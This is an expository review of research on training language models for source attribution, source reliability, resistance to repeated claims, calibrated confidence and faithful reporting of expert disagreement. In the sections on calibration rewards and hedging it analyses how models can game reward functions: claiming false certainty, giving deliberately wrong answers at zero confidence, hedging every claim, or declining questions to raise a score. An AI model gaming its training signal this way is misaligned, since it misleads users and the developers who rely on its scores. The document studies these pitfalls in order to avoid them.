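A domain name shows which website a page came from, but not which study supports a claim. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to name the exact document a claim came from. They created 100,000 short documents from facts about invented people and gave each an identifier. They first trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents and their identifiers. They then trained it to answer questions and cite identifiers for half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

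The position of the identifier made a large difference. Placing it once at the start or end of a document worked badly, probably because the model linked it to the whole text and not to each fact. Placing it at the end worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it, but this makes answers longer. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the new questions correctly and gave the right identifier for 47.3% of those answers, so it got both right about 42% of the time. Repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

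The model also needed to see several versions of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Apart from these shuffled copies, each fact appeared in only one document, so there was always one correct citation and the sources never disagreed.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real documents, including research papers, and identified them by title. They compared two methods on Qwen-2.5-7B. *Passive indexing* adds the title to the end of each passage. *Active indexing* also generates two kinds of questions, with answers. Some questions name a document and ask what it contains. Others ask for information from several related documents, and their answers cite each one. The table shows the share of citations that were correct, with GPT-4.1 for comparison.

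| Source of the questions | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Research papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| New, invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

The comparison with GPT-4.1 is not quite fair, because the software let the Qwen models cite only titles in the collection. For research papers, the test counted only one title per question as correct, although another paper might have supported the answer. By this measure, about two-thirds of the citations to research papers were wrong. Limiting the model to real titles prevents invented references, but a real paper that doesn't support the claim may mislead a reader more easily than an invented one.

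Active indexing improved citation but barely changed accuracy on the questions about papers, which was 65.7% with passive indexing and 66.6% with active indexing. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% on the same questions. On the invented documents, accuracy rose from 24.8% with passive indexing to 31.9% with active indexing.

Reading the same documents more times made the model much better at naming a document's title after seeing the full text (from 27.0% to 74.6%) but slightly worse at naming it after answering a question (from 7.8% to 6.0%). A developer who ran only the first test could wrongly conclude that repetition teaches a model to cite sources for its answers. Active indexing reached 95.2% on the first test and 54.2% on the second.

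Most of the cost comes from the synthetic text. Huang and colleagues generated 2.75 billion tokens from 390 million, about seven times the original amount. That would be impractical for a whole web collection but realistic for systematic reviews and major journals. Khalifa and colleagues also suggest restricting source-aware training to sources known to be reliable. Citing from memory saves money when the model answers questions, because a system that retrieves documents needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question. The two approaches also work well together, since good search results were better than memory, but memory helped when the search returned poor documents.

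The questions that draw on several documents look promising for contested conclusions. A developer could pair the 2014 meta-analysis with Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis, ask how much of the variation in performance practice explains, and train the model on an answer that attributes each figure to the right team. Huang and colleagues did not select documents that disagreed, so this use would need its own test. The developer would also need to check that the generated answers keep the sources' qualifiers.

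### Learning which sources are reliable

Labels would be more useful if a model could learn from experience which ones to believe. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this on a model that had already been through pretraining, Pythia 2.8B:

1. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.
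2. They wrote definitions of these strings, each starting with one of two meaningless tags. "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, means that xyz is Cleopatra.
3. They trained the model on the definitions along with separate questions and answers. For one tag, the answers fitted the definitions, so xyz had been a queen. For the other tag, the answers never fitted.
4. They continued training on definitions of new strings, without any questions. These definitions were all true. A third had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a new tag for comparison.
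5. They asked the model about the new strings.

The model answered more accurately about strings whose definitions had the reliable tag. The definitions in step 4 were equally true, so the model must have learned in step 3 to make more use of text with that tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was larger in bigger models.

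Some results are harder to explain. When the question simply asked for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. The effect also appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. It is therefore too early to say that the model had acquired a general notion of reliability.

The more serious problem for expert findings is that a tag counted as reliable in this experiment if it helped the model predict other text, whether or not anyone had checked the facts. If most of the training text repeats the 10,000-hour rule, sites that repeat it will look reliable and a journal that contradicts it will not. A developer could counter this by adding many questions with answers taken from reference records, so that the expert sources predict the answers better. This would cost little compared with pretraining, but nobody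 seems to have tried it.

Current models have apparently not learned to judge sources well on their own. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models changed their beliefs when a user attributed a claim to a particular source. These changes correlated only weakly with the source's popularity (0.07) and reliability (0.03). Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. When models first had to rate each source, their changes in belief correlated more strongly with their own ratings (0.46) than with the sources' actual reliability (0.09). Poor ratings therefore seem to be a large part of the problem.

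### Training a model to ignore repetition

Even if a model reads its sources well, repeated text in the prompt can override what it would otherwise conclude. Schuster and colleagues developed a training method to prevent this. It uses *distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities of another (the teacher). Both start as Gemma-3-4B, and only the student changes.

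Each training example has two versions. In *U*, two sources make conflicting claims once each. In *R*, one of the claims appears twice. The training minimizes

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The first term keeps the student's answers the same as before when nothing is repeated. The second makes the student answer the repeated version as the teacher answered the unrepeated one.

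Suppose the teacher gives claim A 60% and claim B 40% when each appears once. The student matches these probabilities but gives A only 20% when B appears twice. The first term is zero and *D* in the second is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38, so the loss is about 0.31. If training raises that 20% to 55%, the loss falls to about 0.004.

Schuster and colleagues trained on 1,500 pairs of conflicting claims from newspapers and individuals, then tested on claims from government agencies and social media users, which were not in the training data. They also added an instruction to consider credibility, so the results are not due to training alone. Preferences and shifts are in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

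| Test | Preference for the government claim, before and after | Shift caused by repeating the other claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against a claim with no source | 29.6 → 21.5 | 45.9 → 9.55 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 → 9.1 | 33.2 → 7.2 |

In the first test, the repetition effect fell by 79% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. Subtracting the shift from the preference gives the model's net preference after repetition. Before training, repetition moved the model from favouring the government claim by about 30 points to favouring the repeated claim by about 16. After training, the model still favoured the government claim by about 12 points despite the repetition. Against a repeated social media claim, the remaining preference was only about 2 points.

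The method takes little compute because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters in a small model. But the test again used invented facts and identical copies. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that simply removing duplicates would have worked in this setting, and that they don't know whether the method works in more realistic ones. For expert findings, the repeated version should contain differently worded pages that rely on the same study.

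Training of this kind could also teach a model to ignore every repeated claim. The model might then treat ten independent trials with the same result like a single trial, even though the ten are much better evidence. The training data should therefore include examples in which independent studies agree and the model should become more confident.

### Whether source labels silence lone specialists

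Schuster and colleagues' method preserves the model's existing preferences, and in the test comparing government sources with social media, it strengthened the preference for government. A reasonable objection is that this teaches models to defer to institutions, so a lone specialist who has found an error in an official report would have little chance of influencing the answer, even after explaining the error clearly.

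Schuster and colleagues take the objection seriously. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that institutions can drown out marginalized people who know more about a subject. They also argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. In a 1951 study they cite, Americans trusted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. In an example from the practice literature, a scientific association's web page kept the uncorrected figures for years after the correction.

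Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment shows how this could happen in training. In one variation, one tag usually, but not always, marked true definitions, and the other usually marked false ones. When the link between tag and accuracy was strong, the model relied more on false definitions with the usually reliable tag than on true definitions with the usually unreliable one. It did so even though the training questions contradicted those false definitions. A correct claim from a specialist outside the trusted sources is like a true definition with the usually unreliable tag.

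Explicit ratings carry a similar risk. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Gemma followed it in 1.3% of cases when the prompt described the source as right 20% of the time, and in 58.6% when the prompt put the figure at 90%. For Claude the figures were 2.6% and 20.3%, while GPT-5.4 changed little. Following a source that is usually right can be sensible, but these results show how much harm an inflated rating could do. Ratings of news outlets are also disputed, as *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) acknowledges about the one it uses. And a single score ignores the subject, though a professor of violin may be an excellent source on technique and a poor one on statistics. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) instead starts from the idea that credibility depends on the claim.

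The best reply to the objection is that labels should record who said what without ranking the sources. A label could give the author, the date, the type of document and the study it relies on. The lone specialist's correction would then keep its author's name and be distinguishable from the pages it corrects, and ten retellings of one study would be recognizable as retellings. The result with random strings in place of domain names suggests that labels can be useful without conveying prestige.

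This reply is right about the labels but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model can learn its own ranking from neutral labels, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did. A label also can't distinguish a specialist who has found a real error from a fringe author, so the model has to compare their evidence.

A developer can check whether a model has a hidden ranking of authors and publishers by swapping those names between two documents while leaving the methods and results unchanged. The names in the model's answer should change, but its assessment of the evidence should stay nearly the same.

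## Training a model to express uncertainty and disagreement

Even a model that has learned who said what can merge two opposing expert positions into one intermediate opinion if post-training rewards it for doing so. Rewarding honest uncertainty by comparing the model's stated confidence with what turns out to be true does not prevent this.

### What the reward measures

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it isn't. If 70% of such claims are true, the average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and stating any other probability gives a worse average. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster can't improve the expected score by stating anything other than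 the true probability.

Some sensible-looking penalties fail this test. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalizing the absolute difference instead of the squared difference. In the same example, a forecast of 70% would then receive an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% would receive only 0.30. A model would therefore learn to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

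The Brier score is proper, but it doesn't preserve a split among experts. Suppose half a panel gives an event a 10% chance, the other half gives it 90%, and events like this happen half the time. The table gives two scores for each of three reports a model could make. The outcome score uses the single probability a reader would take from the report. The expert score compares the model's shares for "10%", "50%" and "90%" with the answer of a panelist picked at random, and adds up the squared differences.

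| Model's report | Outcome score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| The experts all say 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Half the experts say 10% and half say 90% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The experts all say 90% | 0.41 | 1.0 |

The first two reports get the same outcome score, because a reader who hears about the split but can't tell which camp is right also arrives at 50%. Training on that score therefore doesn't reward the model for mentioning the camps. The expert score is clearly better for the report that describes them.

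The outcome score is valid, since 50% is the right number for someone placing a bet. A developer can train the model's own forecasts on outcomes and its descriptions of a field on expert answers. Expert answers also work for disputes that no single event will settle, such as how much practice explains differences in skill, but they require a survey or another record of who holds which view.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

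In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess carries no penalty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most tests share this flaw, because they score "I don't know" as 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* after each answer and changed the reward to

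reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. Without the first term, it could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of zero, and get a perfect score.

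The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't work in this formula because its penalties have no limit. If the model had an even chance of being right, its average reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and it would get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which gets 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 general-knowledge questions, most with some of the relevant paragraphs missing. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

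| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward also reduced calibration error much more than prompting did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the reward had an error of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also having the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

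A single number after a short answer doesn't help much with a paragraph that makes ten claims. For longer text, Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used this procedure:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic.
2. A second model merges them into one paragraph. It attaches a confidence phrase to each claim according to how often the claim appeared, such as "I estimate a 30% chance".
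3. The first model trains on the merged paragraphs.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a new paragraph. A software reader uses it to answer a related question, dividing its probability among the possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one.

If the reader assigns a probability of 60% to the correct answer, the reward is −0.51, and if it assigns 5%, the reward is −3.0. A stock phrase such as "more research is needed" raises the reward only if it moves the reader's forecast toward the correct answer.

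Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions and compared it with a version trained only for factual accuracy. Both human and simulated readers of the new model's paragraphs made forecasts that were better calibrated and at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science exam and biomedical questions. The model is old, but rewarding a model for what its readers learn still suits expert findings well.

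The new model also did well on biographies, a task it hadn't trained for, but Band and colleagues attribute some of its accuracy there to less precise claims. One biography was "certain" that a racing engineer had had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars, which is hard to disprove. "Practice matters a good deal" would be equally hard to disprove and equally uninformative. Another weakness is that the confidence phrases initially reflect how often the model repeats a claim. If nine in ten of its paragraphs contained the 10,000-hour rule, the merged paragraph would express about 90% confidence in it. Only the last step could correct this, and only where someone had supplied the right answer.

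### Matching the spread of answers

Calibration rewards train a model to express its own uncertainty. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to reproduce how answers vary between people. They collected over 90 tasks that allow many answers, including opinion surveys and random draws. Each training example describes the task, then lists several answers from the same source in random order, such as one person's replies to a survey. The model learns to predict only the answers. When it predicts the first one, it usually has little information besides the description, so it scores best by giving each possible answer a probability equal to its share of the responses. This training applies the logarithmic score to people's answers, so it has the same advantage as the expert score above.

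The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's answers to questions from international opinion surveys. A divergence of 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Pretrained only | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven question sets and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched the real answers better than the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Its main benefit is therefore avoiding the damage that ordinary post-training does.

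The average divergence was 0.083 for the pretrained models. It was 0.086 after training on about 3,900 examples with varied answers, and 0.111 after training on the same number of examples in the same format but with single right answers. A developer who trains mostly on questions with one right answer should expect to lose some of the spread in the model's answers. However, none of the seven test sets came from a panel of experts, and the trained models often failed to follow precise instructions, such as a word limit.

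Another problem with using this method alone in a chatbot is that the spread appears only over many runs, while each user normally sees one answer. If 59% of philosophers favour compatibilism about free will, a perfectly matched model would argue for it to 59 users in 100 and for something else to the other 41, and none of them would learn that philosophers disagree.

The model needs to state what share of experts gives each answer. A developer could ask it for these percentages from expert surveys and reward it with the expert score. This may be easier than training the model so that its answers over many runs match the experts' shares, since GPT-4o could describe public opinion much better than it could reproduce it by imitating individuals. Nobody seems to have trained a model this way on expert surveys. The reward would need some tolerance for small panels, because a 50% share among 40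 experts has a margin of error of about 15 points as an estimate of the wider field.

### Covering several positions in one answer

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list three different answers in a single response, with a confidence for each. The model's reward is the number of correct answers on the list, minus the average squared error of the confidences.

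On a medical test where several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, this training raised the score for covering correct diagnoses to 0.77, from 0.65 for three samples from a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct only 43% of the time, down from 55%. A short answer that starts with the most likely diagnosis could therefore become less accurate, even though the full list covers more of the correct ones.

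The confidences also show how training can produce *invented minorities*, positions that an answer presents with more support than any expert gives them. On general-knowledge questions with missing information, the correct answer was among the model's three answers less than 30% of the time, so its three confidences should usually have added up to well under 100%. They still tended to add up to 100%, even after training. In one medical example, the model reasoned that bronchitis was less likely than pneumonia, then gave both 30%. If a developer required three positions on every question, answers to settled questions would probably include two positions that no specialist holds.

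Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded coverage more directly, using everyday situations that raise questions of values. Each situation had a list of reference perspectives. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for the share of these it matched, up to 0.3 for not repeating itself, and up to 0.2 for its format. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 21.0 to 47.2 on a 0-to-100 scale of how well answers expressed the reference perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked for several perspectives. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, the trained model scored 0.428, compared with 0.441 for GPT-5.4 and 0.337 for Qwen3-8B without this training but asked for several perspectives.

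This reward would be risky for factual questions. A language model wrote the original perspectives and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues then used software to add more until every situation had at least five. Suppose someone collected five perspectives this way on the claim that vaccines don't cause autism. An answer that gave only the experts' position would cover one of the five, while an answer that added four invented objections could cover them all. The reward penalizes repetition but not unsupported perspectives. That may do little harm when people are weighing values, but on a settled question it would teach the model to present false balance.

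For expert findings, the references should come from the reference record, with no minimum number of positions. The reward should subtract points for any position not in the record, and subtract more points the further the stated shares are from the recorded ones. If the record is marked "shares unknown", the answer should lose points for giving any percentages.

### Preference training on philosophers' answers

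Shi and Haupt, who had models imitate 277 philosophers, also tried to improve one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it on 3,434 real answers by 226 philosophers from the 2009 PhilPapers Survey. They paired each answer with a rejected answer that reversed it, so that "accept" became "reject". They trained the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

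| | Before | After | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance per question | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| Questions with the same answer from every imitated philosopher | 7 | 15 | – |
| Divergence from the human pattern of correlations | 0.155 | 0.062 | 0 |

The links between positions came closer to the human pattern, but the variety of answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028. The philosophers' missing answers don't affect this drop, because both figures come from versions of the same model.

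The improvement in the correlations between answers is also smaller than it looks, because the divergence compares how common strong and weak correlations are, not which questions' answers are correlated. When Shi and Haupt compared the correlations pair by pair, the match with the philosophers rose only from 0.064 to 0.083, where 1 would be perfect.

A developer could easily have missed the loss of variety because the model's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.54 to 0.25 on applied ethics and from 0.69 to 0.32 on the philosophy of religion. A model can reduce this kind of error by moving everyone's answer closer to the average.

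Shi and Haupt leave the cause open. They suggest that the model may have overfitted, that there may have been too little data, or that DPO may favour a single "correct" position. The mathematics of DPO supports the last suggestion. If nothing in the prompt indicates which philosopher is answering, complete training would lead to

new odds = old odds × (odds in the training answers)^(1/β)

where β is again the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the model starts at 50/50 and 60% of philosophers accept a view, so the odds in the training answers are 1.5. Shi and Haupt set β to 0.1, which gives new odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model would accept the view 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would stay at 60%, but only because it started at 50/50. Shi and Haupt trained for just two passes in small steps, so their model probably didn't get this far, but the direction fits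 what they found.

One proposal is to try other values of β. Training directly on the philosophers' answers, as in Spectrum Tuning, seems a better first choice because the target is 60% regardless of where the model starts.

### Keeping a source's qualifiers

No published reward seems to be designed specifically to preserve the limits a source puts on its findings. The closest is in *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a model to summarize an AI agent's long history. Software hides blocks of the history and tries to reconstruct them from the summary. A language model then scores how much of each block the reconstruction recovers and how much of the reconstruction is correct. The reward combines these scores and subtracts a penalty for length.

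A developer could adapt this by hiding only the qualifiers in a paper, such as "30 students at one academy" or "by their own recollection". Hiding whole paragraphs would work less well. If a qualifier were one of 20 facts in a paragraph, leaving it out would lower the recovery score by only about 5%, and the benefit of a shorter text could make up for that.

Training has to keep the check on the reconstruction's accuracy. *MaxIM* (2026) reports a test on chat conversations in which researchers rewarded summaries for being informative but removed the term for consistency. The contradiction rate was 6.48%, compared with 4.27% under the full reward. The paper attributes the difference to the simpler reward encouraging speculative claims.

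### Hedging everything, and graders that punish hedges

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an audit in which an AI agent looks for contested subjects on which more than 33% of a model's answers contain no hedging words. This test could find overconfident answers quickly, but it would make a poor training reward because a model could easily look careful by putting "may" in every answer. An answer such as "Macnamara and colleagues attribute 14% of the variation to practice, while Ericsson and Harwell attribute 29%" might fail, although it describes the disagreement precisely.

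A model can have a low calibration error and still hedge all its claims equally. Suppose half of a model's claims have a 95% chance of being true and the other half 45%. If it states 70% confidence in all of them, its calibration is perfect, because 70% of them are true. The Brier score penalizes this hedging. It is 0.21 for this model and about 0.15 for one that states 95% and 45% where they apply.

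A model can also hedge by giving up. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with one Brier-based reward learned to give up on selected questions, in one case declining to answer in six of eight attempts. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that praising caution or confident brevity in an instruction can change the mix of hedged and confidently wrong answers without making the model more capable. It recommends reporting how often a model hedges and how often it is confidently wrong.

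Graders can discourage a model from expressing uncertainty, partly because raters prefer confident text. Language models that grade answers can have the same bias, even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Llama 3 8B recognized 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers as correct without the hedges, but only 47.8% with them. It also caught more of the wrong answers (87.2%, up from 46.8%), so it was marking hedged answers wrong more often whether or not they were correct. The 70B version changed much less, from 94.8% to 91.8% on correct answers, and human graders showed no such bias.

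Those models are from 2024, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) still describes language-model judges as badly overconfident and easily fooled. It proposes a judge calibrated so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. A judge that marks answers down for stating a source's limits will train the model to leave those limits out, so judges, like reward models, need to be checked with paired summaries.

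Good calibration in one subject may not carry over to another, as Damani and colleagues' results on general-knowledge questions showed. When they trained on mathematics instead, the calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. Starting with a short round of example answers reduced the error on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. A developer who trains on medicine and economics should therefore keep some whole fields, such as climate science, for testing.

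### A paired test set

A test needs to catch both a model that sounds certain about everything and one that hedges everything. One way is to pair each settled claim with a contested claim from the same field, in similar wording:

| Field | Settled | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled performance | Does becoming an expert violinist take extensive training? | Does practice explain most of the difference in skill between violinists? |
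| Climate | Have humans caused most of the warming since 1950? | Will doubling carbon dioxide eventually warm the planet by more than 3°C? |

Pairing a settled question with a contested one on the same subject prevents the model from using the subject as a cue. A model that hedges whenever climate comes up will get the settled climate question wrong. The set should also include dull-sounding questions that experts dispute and politically controversial ones that experts have settled, because a model may otherwise learn to treat public controversy as expert disagreement.

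The score can again come from a reader's estimate of how many experts accept the claim. Suppose the reference record puts the share at 97% for the settled claim and 50% for the contested one, and an answer passes if the reader's estimate is within 10 points. Four models might do as follows:

| Model | Estimate, settled claim | Estimate, contested claim | Average squared error | Pair passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
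| Certain about both | 97% | 95% | 0.101 | No (overconfidence) |
| Gives two equal sides for both | 55% | 50% | 0.088 | No (false balance) |
| Hedges both slightly | 80% | 80% | 0.059 | No (both errors) |
| Tells them apart | 94% | 55% | 0.002 | Yes |

The third model has a lower average error than the first two, even though its answers don't distinguish between the claims. A test should therefore pass a pair only if both answers pass. Scoring each answer separately would give the first two models 50%, while scoring by pairs gives them zero.

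If the shares are unknown, the reader can instead say whether experts agree, disagree or mostly don't know, and name the positions. The tester should report the rates of overconfidence and false balance separately, because they need opposite corrections. With 100 pairs, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so detecting a small improvement requires more pairs.

A developer could also train the model on a different set of pairs, giving it a point only when both answers in a pair pass. A model that always hedged or never hedged would then earn nothing. But if the model almost never passed both at first, it would have too few successes to learn from, so the developer might have to start by rewarding each answer separately.
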